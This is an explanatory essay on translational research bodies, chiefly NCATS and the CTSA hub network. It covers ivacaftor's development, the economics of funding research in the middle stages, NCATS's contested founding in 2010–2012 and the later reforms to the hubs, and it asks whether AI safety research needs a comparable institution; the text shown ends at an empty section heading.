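# Dedicated translational research institutions: NCATS, the CTSA program and similar bodies, and whether AI safety research needs one

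## What a translational institution is and what it is meant to fix

A translational institution is an organization that exists to move research results into use, usually with public money. The best known is the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), which Congress created in December 2011 inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. NCATS runs the Clinical and Translational Science Awards (CTSA) programme, which gives grants to university medical centres. Britain, Germany and other countries have bodies with similar aims, some in medicine and some in manufacturing.

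NCATS's strategic plan for 2025–2030 defines translation as turning observations made in the laboratory, the clinic or the community into interventions that improve health. Outside medicine the end product may be a manufacturing process or an engineering practice, but the task is still to make one group's findings usable by another.

Universities and non-profits produce some of the research on making AI systems safe, but only the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) can build safety methods into those models. People concerned with AI safety look at translational institutions because medicine has spent two decades and a good deal of money on a similar gap between research and use.

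### One drug's path

Ivacaftor was the first marketed drug to act on the underlying defect in cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that fills the lungs with mucus and infection. At the end of the 1980s, half of patients died by about age 18 (Welsh, 2024, *The arc of discovery, from the description of cystic fibrosis*).

The path starts in laboratories. *Welsh, González, and Negulescu share Lasker Award recognizing transformative treatments* (Singer and Budinger, 2025) describes how Paul Quinton reported in 1983 that the sweat ducts of people with cystic fibrosis let too little chloride through, and how a group under Francis Collins and Lap-Chee Tsui identified the faulty gene in 1989. Michael Welsh's laboratory in Iowa then showed that the gene codes for a chloride channel. His group also found that cooling the cells brought the most common faulty version of the channel back to the cell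 surface, where it partly worked, which suggested that a chemical might do the same. The NIH, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (a private research funder), the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (a patients' charity) and other donors paid for this work, as governments and charities normally do at this stage.

The next step was to find the chemical by testing large numbers of compounds on living cells. Aurora Biosciences, a company in San Diego, had automated tests that could do this at a scale Welsh calls "not feasible in academia". A company normally has to raise the money for such a search from its own investors, but in 2000 the Foundation put $30 million into Aurora. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora a year later and continued the programme. Knowledge at Wharton's *How the Kalydeco Deal Will Shape Philanthropy's Future* puts the Foundation's total investment at $150 million over 15 years.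 The Foundation's help was not only financial. By its own account, given in Campbell (2018) in *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress*, researchers built and shared tests that used airway cells from lung transplant patients, and a patient registry guided the design of trials.

A company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug in people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a few volunteers, phase 2 trials look for an effect in patients, and phase 3 trials test whether the effect holds in a much larger group. Companies pay for most of this work. The FDA approved ivacaftor after its trials, in January 2012, for patients with one particular mutation.

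After approval, ivacaftor cost about $300,000 per patient per year, so insurers required doctors to get permission before prescribing it. *Ivacaftor Therapy in CF Patients*, itself a report from a single clinic, explains that insurers often wanted published data from after approval before they added a new therapy to their lists. Insurers and public health systems pay for the drug at this stage, but who pays for research on its use varies. Ivacaftor alone suits only about 1 patient in 20. A later three-drug combination that includes it works for carriers of the most common mutation, and Welsh reports that lung transplants for the sickest patients fell by nearly 80% within two years of its arrival.

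### The stages, T0 to T4

Medical researchers label the steps of such a path T0 to T4. The definitions below follow *Translating Alcohol Research*, which adapts them from an NCATS document.

| Stage | What happens | In ivacaftor's case |
|---|---|---|
| T0, basic discovery | Laboratory research on the mechanisms of a disease | The chloride defect, the gene, the channel |
| T1, translation to humans | Tests of whether a laboratory discovery has a clinical effect | First tests in people |
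| T2, translation to patients | Trials of a new treatment under controlled conditions | Vertex's randomized trials |
| T3, translation to practice | Research on using the treatment in ordinary care | Reports from clinics after approval |
| T4, translation to population | Research on what affects the health of whole populations | Counts of transplants and survival across all patients |

Aurora's charity-funded search for a compound is missing from the table because the schemes place it differently. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, counted preclinical work as part of T0, while NCATS made it a separate stage and left basic research outside the translational spectrum. *Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program* (Surkis, Hogle and colleagues, 2016) shows how hard it is to sort papers consistently into such vaguely defined stages. Staff from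 five CTSA institutions agreed on definitions and then sorted published papers by stage. In three pilot rounds, all the coders agreed on between 0 and 14% of papers. Unanimity among seven or more coders is a hard test, but even when one dissenter was allowed, the figure never passed 25%. Agreement improved when the coders used a detailed checklist.

Despite the numbering, research can also move backward through the stages, which NCATS describes in its *Translational Science Spectrum* as "not linear or unidirectional". In cystic fibrosis research, for example, the cells that made the laboratory tests possible came from patients.

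### The valley of death

The "valley of death" is the stretch between basic research and a marketable product, which neither science funders nor investors readily pay for. In drug development, *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* (Lo, 2021) places it between fundamental research and trials in people. De-risking a drug candidate means doing the early, uncertain work so that a company will take over the rest. Lo's example is a drug that has come through phase 2 with clear signs of working, after which billions of dollars become available. *Mapping the translational science policy 'valley of death'* describes a second valley that some writers see between clinical research and everyday practice, which is where ivacaftor's trouble with insurers belongs.

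Spending data partly support this picture, showing that public money is concentrated in early research. Zhou, Jackson and Ledley (2023), in *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs*, traced $247 billion of NIH money to research connected with 387 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2019. About 85% of it went to basic research on the drugs' biological targets and 3.3% to phased clinical trials. On average, the NIH spent roughly a quarter as much per drug as industry did in phase 1 and about 4% as much in phase 3. Overall, though, Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, found that on comparable accounting the NIH spent no less per approved drug than companies did. Both studies cover only drugs that reached the market, so they don't show how many good candidates were abandoned between basic research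 and approval for lack of funding.

Long delays are weaker evidence of a failure in translation than people often assume. *Distinguishing between translational science and translational research in CTSA pilot studies* cites an estimate of 17 to 23 years from the publication of an important basic discovery to its use in practice. Ivacaftor was approved some 22 years after the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene. For part of that time nobody knew what the gene did, and no amount of funding could have produced a drug at that stage.

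### The case for public money in the middle

Economists give three reasons why companies might neglect this stretch even when the work is worth doing.

One problem is that rivals can use what a company learns. When a company tests whether a disease mechanism will respond to a drug, a positive result shows its rivals that the approach works, and a negative result saves them the expense of trying it. A patent protects a compound, but it does much less to protect the knowledge that an approach works or a better way of running a trial. Because the company that goes first pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, each company has a reason to wait for another to do the work.

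Risk is another, and Lo illustrates it with numbers typical of a cancer drug. An investor puts in $200 million, waits ten years, and has a 5% chance of holding something worth $12.3 billion and a 95% chance of holding nothing. The expected return of 11.9% a year sounds attractive, but the standard deviation is 423.5%, and most of Lo's students decline the bet when offered it. If a fund backs 150 such projects at once, for $30 billion, and they succeed or fail independently, the expected return stays the same, the standard deviation drops to 34.6%, and the chance of at least three successes is 98%. Taken alone, then, the risk argument supports bigger pools of money, but not necessarily public ones. Lo's remedy is a private fund that could sell bonds. The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, since projects that rest on the same mistaken biology fail together.

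The remaining reason is delay. Companies usually patent a drug soon after inventing it, so a long trial uses up years in which they could sell it without competition. *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines this effect in cancer. Trials in late-stage patients show quickly whether a drug prolongs life, while trials in early-stage patients can take ten years or more, and companies do far more research on late-stage disease. Because early cancers might simply be harder to treat, the paper also looks at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators routinely accept a blood-cell count as a stand-in for survival and trials can be short even for the milder forms. Between 1973 and 2003, survival in these blood cancers improved for mild and deadly forms alike, while in other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadly ones (American Economic Association,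 *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?*, 2015). The paper values the drugs that were not developed because of long trials at tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States. That figure depends on blood cancers being a fair guide to what would have happened in other cancers with shorter trials, which is debatable.

None of this shows that the remedy has to be a public institution. Budish and colleagues consider subsidies for neglected research, changes to patents, and wider use of stand-in measures. In cystic fibrosis, a charity funded the work and then sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, 2014). The strongest argument for public money is that others can copy the results, because neither a bigger fund nor a longer patent gives anyone a reason to pay for knowledge that everybody can use.

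### Translational research and translational science

NCATS justifies its existence with that kind of knowledge. Translational research moves a particular result towards use, as in Aurora's search for a cystic fibrosis drug. Translational science studies the process of translation itself, to make it faster or more reliable for many results at once. The blood-cell count is an example, because it shortens trials for many drugs and no single company had much reason to establish it for the others. The Albert Einstein College of Medicine lists other shared obstacles, including predicting whether a compound will be toxic, recruiting people for trials, combining data from different sources and completing ethics review paperwork.

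In its early days, NCATS said that it studies translation and performs translational research, but that its focus on translational science as a discipline sets it apart from every other organization. *Challenges in catalyzing and sustaining research in translational science* quotes that statement and adds that the terms are still poorly understood twelve years later.

In January 2024, the CTSA hub at the University of Washington asked its staff for ideas in translational science. Its reviewers concluded that most of the proposals were translational research with little or no translational science in them. In a small test reported in *Steps toward developing an algorithm to facilitate recognition of translational science* (Martin, Saelens and colleagues, 2026), 19 of the hub's faculty and staff then judged published papers, and agreement was poor. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and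 1 is perfect agreement, the median across all the judgements was 0.39 for translational science and 0.22 for translational research. Ten people who had only the official definition scored 0.61 for translational science on a first set of papers. With detailed guidance and a different set of papers, the same people scored 0.33 and a new group scored 0.18.

These results come from one hub, and only one of the judges had much laboratory experience, which matters because they agreed least on laboratory papers. But the judges work inside the programme, and if they can't reliably identify translational science, a funder will have trouble checking whether it is funding any.

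### What such bodies do, and what to ask of them

A translational institution can do four things. It can fund other people's projects. It can provide shared services, such as statisticians, trial staff or expensive equipment, that a single project could not afford. It can employ its own scientists to do the technical work. Or it can act as an intermediary between researchers and the people who might use their work.

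Most translational institutions combine these functions. NCATS funds others and runs its own laboratories, while the CTSA hubs mainly supply services, training and small pilot grants. England's Biomedical Research Centres fund research in hospitals that work with universities. EATRIS, a European network, connects outside users with its members' facilities. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes and Britain's Catapult centres do technical work for and with companies, and Manufacturing USA brings firms and universities together on shared projects.

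Five questions make such different bodies comparable:

- Who pays?
- Who chooses the projects?
- Who is meant to use the result?
- Why would they?
- How would anyone know that it worked?

These questions are easier to answer for ivacaftor than for a CTSA hub. Donors paid, and the charity chose the project. A drug company was expected to use the result, and it had a reason to because the charity took on part of the early risk and the finished drug sold for a very high price. Success meant an approved drug and healthier patients. A CTSA hub's statistician usually helps another researcher, often at the same university, and any patient who benefits is several steps and many years away.

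Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme. Suppose two agencies each spend $60 million on 20 drug candidates. Agency A picks the most promising ones, and companies take over 8 of them. Companies would have taken over 5 of those anyway, so A has added 3, at $20 million each. Agency B picks candidates that companies have turned down. Companies take over only 4, but they would have taken over none of these without B, so B has added 4, at $15 million each. An annual report that counts successes would show A doing twice as well as B, even though B added more.

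Nobody observes the 5, and nobody observes what would have happened to ivacaftor without the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's money. The Foundation credits its own support for nearly every cystic fibrosis drug on the market in 2014. But Singer and Budinger say biotechnology companies started work on the faulty channel in the mid-to-late 1990s, before the $30 million went to Aurora, and Campbell dates the first such efforts to 1998. Some company might have reached the same drug later without the charity's money, or none might have. A single drug offers no comparison, so an evaluation of a larger programme has to compare the candidates, researchers or universities that received help with others that did not.

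## The founding of NCATS and the dispute over NIH's role in drug development

In May 2010, NIH director Francis Collins, whose group had helped find the cystic fibrosis gene, asked the NIH Scientific Management Review Board how the agency should organize its work on new treatments. The board advises on opening, closing and rearranging parts of the NIH. Collins wanted an answer by December so that any proposal could go into the president's budget request for fiscal year 2012, which would begin on 1 October 2011.

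On 7 December 2010 the NIH Scientific Management Review Board recommended a new centre. Its *Report on Translational Medicine and Therapeutics* (2010) gives the vote as 12 to 1, but the minutes give 13 to 1. The board reasoned that geneticists had found hundreds of new drug targets (molecules in the body that a drug might act on) just as companies were cutting back on research. The NIH already ran programmes covering much of early drug development, but in different parts of the agency. The table shows the main ones, with 2010 budgets from a presentation to the board (2010).

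| Programme | What it did | Budget in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical and Translational Science Awards (CTSA) | Grants to university medical centres | About $480 million |
| Molecular Libraries | Robotic testing of large collections of compounds for academic scientists | $113 million |
| Therapeutics for Rare and Neglected Diseases (TRND) | Preclinical work on drugs for diseases that attract few companies | $25 million |
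| Rapid Access to Interventional Development (RAID) | Manufacturing, animal toxicity tests and similar services for outside researchers | $5 million |

NCATS would also include an office for rare diseases, a joint research programme with the FDA, and the Cures Acceleration Network, a grant scheme for treatments that the market neglects. Congress had authorized the network in 2010 but had not yet funded it. The existing programmes came from the National Human Genome Research Institute, the Common Fund (a pool of money under the NIH director) and the National Center for Research Resources (NCRR).

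### The end of NCRR

NCRR paid for things that many laboratories share, such as primate colonies, stocks of research organisms, expensive instruments and the training of laboratory vets. The CTSA programme took up about 40% of NCRR's $1.2 billion budget. The NIH planned to move that programme to the new centre, distribute the rest among other institutes and close NCRR.

According to the board's *Meeting Summary* (2010), NCRR's director, Barbara Alving, suggested the opposite, that NCRR, already a large body, take in the three smaller programmes after a review of the costs. She said that the new centre's aims were only part of what NCRR already did. The three programmes cost $143 million in total. Arthur Rubenstein, who chaired the board's working group, replied that his group had considered using an existing institute and decided that one was unlikely to produce a bold new effort. This was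 a general judgement about how organizations behave and did not rest on any particular failure at NCRR.

Grantees mostly objected to the order of events. The board voted for the new centre first and only then asked the NIH to study the effects on NCRR, with a report due in about three months. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which represents laboratory scientists, asked the board to wait and doubted that a new bureaucracy would speed anything up. The heads of 44 of the 48 NCRR-funded centres that develop laboratory technology signed a statement about the plan. Their representative told the board that more than 7,000 investigators relied on these centres.

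Hughes (2011) reported in *Lost in translation* that the NIH had received some 1,100 comments by February. The Nobel laureate Elizabeth Blackburn wrote to protect the national stock of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that many biologists study, and a geneticist in Alabama asked who would train the next generation of mouse pathologists. Such services are easy to overlook, and their users feared that an institute with another main purpose would let them lapse.

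No NCRR staff served on the task force that decided where its programmes would go. The NIH said that it wanted members with no stake in the outcome, and that the task force consulted NCRR's experts. The NIH also said it had no plans to eliminate any programme. It aimed to keep all the staff employed, but warned that some would have to change jobs.

### Drug development as a scientific problem

Collins made his case publicly on 6 July 2011 in *Reengineering Translational Science* (Collins, 2011). He wrote that getting from the discovery of a target to an approved drug took about 13 years on average. More than 95% of attempts failed, and each success cost over $1 billion, including the cost of failures. Scientists knew the molecular cause of about 4,000 conditions but had treatments for about 200 of them.

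Collins thought the problem lay in the steps between basic research, which was producing targets faster than ever, and clinical trials, which companies were good at running. In his view, researchers had carried out many of these steps in the same way for a decade or more, and hardly anyone had studied the steps themselves. He called many of the problems precompetitive, meaning that rival companies would share the benefit of a solution, and he thought the private sector alone was unlikely to supply one.

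Toxicity is the clearest example. About a third of failures among new drugs come from toxic effects that animal and cell tests did not predict, according to NCATS's acting director, Thomas Insel, in *Fiscal Year 2013 Budget Request* (2012). The NIH and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, each committed about $70 million over five years to developing a chip carrying living human tissue that might reveal such effects earlier. If it worked, every drug company could use it. Collins had similar hopes for better ways to confirm that a drug's target plays a role in human disease, for trials that can be adjusted as results come in, and for measurements that show early whether a patient is responding to treatment. He also wanted NCATS to act as a broker between companies with abandoned compounds and researchers who might find a use for them.

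Collins cited the Human Genome Project, which he had led, as a precedent. In 1990 reading DNA was slow, expensive and of uneven quality, and an organized public effort changed that despite warnings that it would take money from other research. Collins admitted that the parallel was imprecise. Sequencing is one operation repeated many times, and the cost of reading a given length of DNA is an obvious measure of progress. Drug development is a series of quite different steps, and a better method for one of them can be confirmed only years later, when the drugs chosen with it succeed or fail.

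It was also somewhat unclear whether the centre would make tools for drug development or develop drugs itself. A chip for testing toxicity is a tool, but the TRND programme worked on actual drugs, with 20 projects under way in early 2012. Insel told Congress that the NIH chose these projects as experiments on the development process as well as for their medical value, but to an outsider such experiments look much like drug development.

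### A missed start and a smaller budget

Collins had promised to open the centre on 1 October 2011. Scientific American's *Congressional Paralysis Puts NIH Drug-Development Center in Limbo*, reprinted from *Nature*, reports that Congress had to approve NCATS explicitly in its 2012 spending bill but had not written the bill by September. When Collins announced a search for a director in June, Denny Rehberg, the Montana Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the NIH, complained to the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, that he had seen no proper budget for the centre. She sent a reply that ran to 79 pages with attachments. The NIH also drafted an exception that would have let NCATS open on a reduced budget under a stopgap law, but the centre had not opened by October.

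President Obama signed the spending bill on 23 December, and Collins (2011) announced the signing the same day in *NIH Launches National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences*. Congress gave NCATS the section of federal law that had defined NCRR, and NCRR ceased to exist.

NCATS's first budget was $576.5 million, a fifth less than the $721.6 million requested, according to Pink Sheet's *Appropriations Negotiators Allow NIH Translational Science Center Launch*. That was under 2% of the $30.62 billion that Collins reported for the NIH as a whole. More than 80% of it went to the CTSA programme, as Roll Call's *Health Care* noted, and $10 million to the Cures Acceleration Network. That left roughly $100 million for everything else, about a tenth of what Collins said it cost to produce one successful drug. A centre that small could hardly compete with the pharmaceutical industry, but it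 was also fair to ask how much it could achieve.

### The hearing of March 2012

Rehberg's subcommittee heard these arguments on 20 March 2012, when it questioned Collins and Insel and then heard three outside witnesses. One of them, Roy Vagelos, who had run research at Merck for ten years and the whole company for nine, said that he probably would not have started NCATS. He told the members that anyone who thought it would do something that industry considered critical and was not already doing would have to "believe in fairies". In his milder written testimony, *Statement of P. Roy Vagelos, M.D* (2012), he allows that NCATS "might be incrementally helpful" and approves of work on toxicity chips, research on biological markers and training for clinical researchers.

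Vagelos had interests in both drug development and basic research. He chaired Regeneron, a drug company, and testified for a society of biochemists that wanted more money for basic research. The other two witnesses, from the biotechnology industry's trade association and a Parkinson's disease charity, supported the NIH's plans, according to *NIH Director Dr. Collins Testifies Before the House on FY2013 Budget* (2012), an account by the eye-research lobby NAEVR. So industry was not united against the centre. Small biotechnology firms may have expected to gain more than a large company would from public help with early work.

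Vagelos used the history of statins, which lower cholesterol, to argue that industry already turns basic research into drugs. Academic scientists, mostly with NIH money, worked out how the body makes cholesterol and which enzyme controls the rate. Companies then competed to find drugs that block that enzyme. The Japanese company Sankyo found the first, and Merck followed with lovastatin, which the FDA approved in 1987. In his view, most important drugs of the previous 30 years had a similar history, with the NIH supplying the basic knowledge.

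One episode in his account supports the opposite view. Sankyo abruptly stopped its human trials and refused to say why. Merck heard rumours of tumours in animals and suspended its own human trials of lovastatin for two years while it ran more animal tests, which showed that the drug was safe. Merck may have spent much of that time on a question that Sankyo could have answered. Collins wanted NCATS to publish failures as well as successes, and to fund better toxicity tests. NCATS could not have forced Sankyo to explain its decision, but better tests might have shortened Merck's delay.

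Both men also cited a newer example, PCSK9, a protein that helps to regulate cholesterol. For Vagelos it repeated the history of statins, because academics had made the discovery and several companies, with Regeneron apparently in front, were racing to use it. Collins cited it because studies of people born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene had given early human evidence that blocking the protein might prevent heart disease. The two accounts are compatible. Companies move fast once there is human evidence for a target, and the open question was whether producing more such evidence required a special centre. Ordinary research had produced it for PCSK9 before NCATS existed, which favours Vagelos, although we can't tell from one success how many other targets went untested.

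Doubts about whether the NIH had the resources or expertise to make much difference go back to the board's vote, when BioCentury's *Translation under one roof* (2010) reported them. Collins answered that NIH-supported researchers were the source of 20% of the new compounds that the FDA gave priority review between 1990 and 2007. That is good evidence that they can invent important drugs, but weaker evidence that the NIH could improve how companies develop them. Collins himself said that private partners had been essential in such cases. His answer on money was to share costs with others, as in the chip project with DARPA.

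**Whether NCATS would compete with companies.** Rehberg insisted Congress had never meant the NIH to become a drug developer. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked why the NIH would duplicate what companies might do with their own patents when some diseases had almost no research. Collins had already written that NCATS would avoid any project of immediate commercial interest, and Insel promised it would complement private efforts.

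NIH's role was less clear for abandoned drugs. Insel called the search for new uses of existing compounds probably the fastest and cheapest route to new therapies. Vagelos called the search for a use for an unapproved drug "a fishing expedition". For drugs already on sale, he said, the owner should pay for the trials, since it would collect the profits. That reasoning holds while the drug is under patent, but the owner has much less reason to pay once other manufacturers can sell the same drug, a case Vagelos did not address.

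Collins answered the concern that basic science would pay for NCATS by saying that the centre consisted almost entirely of programmes the NIH already funded, and that basic research had kept a steady share of about 54% of the agency's spending. This is convincing for the first year, because little money moved between kinds of research. It is less convincing for later years, because if the NIH's total budget stays flat, any growth at NCATS has to come out of the agency's other spending. The administration wanted $639 million for NCATS in 2013, an increase of $64 million, while Collins was telling the same subcommittee that young investigators had a one-in-six chance of winning a grant, down from one in three a decade earlier.

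### The limit on clinical trials

By then, Congress had required NCATS to form partnerships in ways that avoided duplicating or competing with industry (U.S. Code, *National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences*, 2014). Under this text, which was in force until 2016, NCATS could provide infrastructure for trials of any phase but could support the trials themselves only to the end of phase 2A. Researchers commonly divide phase 2 into 2A, small trials to find a first sign that a drug works, and 2B, larger trials to establish the dose and the size of the effect.

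For rare diseases, NCATS could support trials through the end of phase 2B if it met three conditions. It had to give 120 days' public notice, receive no credible and timely written plans from another organization to continue the work or run similar trials, and ensure that the government took on no liability beyond the value of the award.

The second condition was a simple test of additionality, applied before any money was spent. It was a rough test because a company that was undecided, or that preferred to let the government pay, could stay silent. It also applied only to the exception. In all other cases, Congress relied on a fixed stopping point, early enough that a drug candidate for a common disease could lose NCATS's support before it had the phase 2 results that attract investors.

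Companies were wary at first of letting NCATS into phase 3 trials, but by 2015 they welcomed it, according to Pink Sheet's *NIH Translational Science Center Gets Expanded Powers In Cures Bill* (2015). In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, and section 2037 raised both limits. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, NCATS may now support trials to the end of phase 2B in general and to the end of phase 3 for rare diseases, on the same three conditions. Section 2037 also requires NCATS to list the methods and tools it has developed and to say which of them the FDA uses in reviewing products. Before that, its reports had to list the tools still in development, the molecules under study and the work handed over to industry.

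### What each side expected

The NIH said it would judge NCATS in the long run by how much it sped up new treatments, particularly for rare and neglected diseases, but it set no numerical target and left the short-term measures for later. Collins's figures of 13 years to develop a drug and a 95% failure rate could serve as a baseline, but too many other things affect these national averages to credit or blame a centre of this size for changes in them. His argument also implies that companies and regulators should be using NCATS's tools for drugs that NCATS did not itself develop, a narrower claim that can be checked.

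Vagelos expected NCATS to have little effect on drug development, and he thought abandoned compounds in particular had a very low chance of success. He never said the chance was zero, so a single approved drug would not refute him. A fair test would compare abandoned compounds with ordinary drug candidates, which also nearly always fail, on both success rate and cost per success.

Rehberg's fear would be justified if NCATS paid for work that a company was ready to do. If the laboratory scientists were right, basic research's share of NIH spending would fall from about 54%. NCRR's former grantees could be right even if that share held steady, because the stock centres and training programmes they worried about are too small to affect it noticeably.

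## How the CTSA hub network was designed and reorganized

The NIH launched the Clinical and Translational Science Awards in 2006 to give researchers at university medical centres the practical help they need to run studies in patients. Five years later, the programme received more than four-fifths of NCATS's first budget. Each medical centre that holds an award forms a hub with its partner hospitals and clinics. The network grew quickly to about 60 hubs and has stayed near that number since 2013, but the NIH has several times changed how it funds the hubs and what it asks of them.

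### One investigator and her trial

Suppose a doctor at a university hospital wants to test whether a drug helps people with diabetes, but she has never run a trial. NIH's *Clinical and Translational Science Award (UM1 Clinical Trial Optional)* (PAR-21-293), the 2021 call for hub applications, lists the ways her hub can help.

A statistician at the hub works out how many patients she needs. Regulatory staff advise her on filing an IND and help with the consent form and with reporting side effects. Data specialists search the hospital's electronic records for patients who might qualify. The hub can also supply research nurses and coordinators, recruit participants, and run blood tests or scans. However, NCATS expects the medical centre or another funder to pay for most of the staff and facilities that clinical research requires.

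An investigator whose hospital has too few patients for a trial can get free advice on running it at several sites from the Trial Innovation Network, a CTSA project. The minutes of NCATS's *42nd Meeting of the Advisory Council* (2026) mention some of the network's tools, including a platform for finding participants and software for randomly assigning them to treatments. Junior faculty can also compete for K12 awards, which pay for protected research time and mentoring. Research nurses and coordinators can take the hub's courses in running trials.

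Money for the trial itself is harder to get from the hub. Every hub awards small pilot grants to projects chosen by a committee at the hub. But under the 2021 rules, a hub can't spend pilot money on advancing one particular treatment, so it can't fund a trial that only tests a diabetes drug. The NIH uses almost the same example in its funding call to distinguish translational research from translational science. Our investigator could apply for a pilot grant if she used her trial to test a new way of recruiting patients that might work for other diseases too. Otherwise she needs a grant from somewhere else, and the hub's staff can then work on her project without asking NCATS first.

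So a hub mostly makes other people's research easier, and its own share in a successful trial is hard to measure.

### From 12 centres to 61

The NIH had funded clinical research facilities at hospitals through its General Clinical Research Centers for more than 40 years before the CTSA programme began. The Institute of Medicine's *The CTSA Program at NIH* (2013) describes the new awards as a direct outgrowth of those centres. The NIH created the awards under its 2004 Roadmap for Medical Research, a response to the slow passage of discoveries into medical practice. The agency wanted each institution to combine its facilities, expertise and training, and to test research policies that others could copy.

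Twelve institutions won awards in the first round. Seven years later the program had 61 hubs, with budgets between $4 million and $23 million a year. In fiscal year 2011 the hubs supported 501 early-career researchers and 469 trainees.

The NIH had also asked the hubs to form a national consortium, which they largely governed themselves. It had three leadership committees, five committees for strategic goals and 14 for particular functions, along with interest groups, task forces and working groups. The programme got new managers at the NIH when it moved to NCATS in fiscal 2012, but the consortium kept this structure. A coordinating centre at Vanderbilt University had just begun to collect good practices and encourage other hubs to adopt them.

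### The review of 2013

Congress wanted an outside review of the programme, and in July 2012 the NIH commissioned one from the Institute of Medicine. The institute's 13-member committee published its report, with seven recommendations, on 25 June 2013, according to a notice from the University of Southern California's hub, *Institute of Medicine Report Highlights Opportunities for CTSA Program* (SC CTSI, 2013).

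The committee called the programme a worthwhile investment but thought it was too loosely run. It wanted NCATS to take charge, set measurable goals and reserve some money for joint projects with other NIH institutes and outside partners. A single steering committee under an NCATS chair would replace the consortium's existing leadership. Individual hubs would concentrate on what they did best, while the network as a whole covered everything from early research to community health. The remaining recommendations dealt with evaluation, training, community engagement and research on children's health.

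The report's findings on evaluation somewhat weaken its favourable verdict. The Institute of Medicine found that the hubs had no common high-level measures of success and that NCATS's plans for judging them were unclear. It could find no data on how much the universities were contributing, and relied on testimony that the contributions were large. The committee could describe the hubs' work and hear from people who valued it, but it had little basis for comparing hubs.

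NCATS first changed the programme's structure. It issued no call for new hub applications in fiscal 2014 while it reorganized, according to a note in NCATS's *CTSA Program Funded Activities and Other Sources*. In February 2014 it replaced the old committees with a 15-member steering committee. According to SC CTSI's *NCATS Council Working Group Releases Findings In Response to IOM Report*, NCATS also asked a group of its advisers to work out measurable goals for the programme, the first step towards common metrics, measures that all hubs report in the same way.

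Agreeing on what to measure has taken longer. When NCATS staff proposed renewing the Trial Innovation Network in May 2026, they planned to track the speed of trials, participation, the use of new tools and the number of publications. Jonathan Himmelfarb, a member of the advisory council, told them to prioritize changes in medical practice over publication counts. The Institute of Medicine had asked for measures beyond publications and grants in 2013.

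### Three shared systems

By July 2021, when the NIH published its new call, the programme had also set up at least three national projects to deal with problems that no hub could solve alone.

**The Trial Innovation Network** helps investigators who need several hospitals for one trial. Each hospital has its own contracts, staff and habits, and one slow hospital can delay the rest. The network gives advice and has written standard agreements that hospitals can use instead of negotiating from scratch. But Robin Mermelstein, another council member, said in 2026 that contracting across sites was a persistent difficulty, and Himmelfarb pointed to uneven performance among the sites.

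**SMART IRB** lets hospitals taking part in the same study rely on one ethics review. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve a study before researchers enrol anyone. In a trial at 20 hospitals, 20 boards may review the same plan and ask for different changes. NCATS's *Congressional Justification FY 2027*, the centre's budget request, dates SMART IRB's launch to 2018 and counts more than 7,000 collaborations since then. NCATS also claims large time savings, but its director, Joni Rutter, told the council that more institutions still needed to adopt the system.

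The third project, the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), pools patient records. Hospitals record the same facts in different ways, so researchers have to convert the records to a common format before they can study several hospitals together. N3C converts the records centrally and keeps them in a secure store for researchers to analyse. NCATS has since extended it beyond Covid and renamed it the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative.

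In 2026 NCATS proposed a prize competition that would use N3C to test statistical and machine-learning models at several health systems. A model that performs well on one hospital's records often does much worse on another's, and a researcher with data from a single hospital can't detect this. N3C is probably the clearest example of what the network can do that separate hubs could not, although institutions outside the CTSA programme also contribute records.

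### A new award in 2021

Hubs previously applied under an NIH category for specialized centres, as in NIH's *Clinical and Translational Science Award U54* (2015), with one application covering both a hub's services and its training grants. The 2021 call separated them. A university now submits one application for the hub, another for the required K12 programme, and more if it wants the optional training grants. If reviewers like the hub but not its K12 plan, the NIH can fund the hub and let the university reapply for the K12.

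The hub application has five parts: the overall plan, management, training and outreach, services and pilot grants, and a research programme. Under the research programme, which was new, each hub must study at least one significant obstacle to translation and produce something that people working on other diseases can use. This moved the hubs closer to translational science, but it added a requirement even though the 2013 review had found that they were trying to do too much. The NIH did add that it didn't expect every hub to be expert in everything.

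An award can last seven years, up from five. The most a hub can request depends on the average NIH funding the university and its partners have received over five years. The NIH kept the same limits when it reissued the call in 2024, again as *Clinical and Translational Science Award (UM1 Clinical Trial Optional)*, but has since raised the funding needed to qualify for each. The figures below are yearly and exclude overhead.

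| Most a hub can request | Average NIH funding required, 2024 deadlines | Average NIH funding required, 2026 deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| $6.5 million | Over $340 million | Over $400 million |
| $5.0 million | $250–340 million | $265–400 million |
| $3.6 million | $155–250 million | $190–265 million |
| $2.6 million | Under $155 million | Under $190 million |

A university with $350 million of NIH funding could therefore request $6.5 million in 2024 but only $5.0 million in 2026. Size is a reasonable guide to how many investigators a hub has to serve, but it doesn't measure how well the hub serves them. A small university can't receive more than $2.6 million, even with an excellent plan.

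The NIH also began moving the hubs from its research centres budget category to research project grants in fiscal 2023. NCATS says the change makes applications more efficient, allows more targeted review and gives applicants more flexibility. Hubs switch as their old awards end. NCATS funded 24 of the old centre awards in fiscal 2025 and 13 in 2026, and expects to fund none in 2027.

This could expose hubs to rules written for ordinary research grants. For 2027, the administration plans to pay for every year of a new research project grant out of the first year's budget. A seven-year hub award of $2.6 million a year would then require $18.2 million at once, before overhead. The average new research grant in NCATS's request is about $3.2 million, which suggests that NCATS doesn't plan to fund many hubs this way. Congress had already limited such advance payments in its 2026 spending agreement,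 according to Clinical Research Forum, an association that represents institutions with CTSA grants.

### The 95 percent promise

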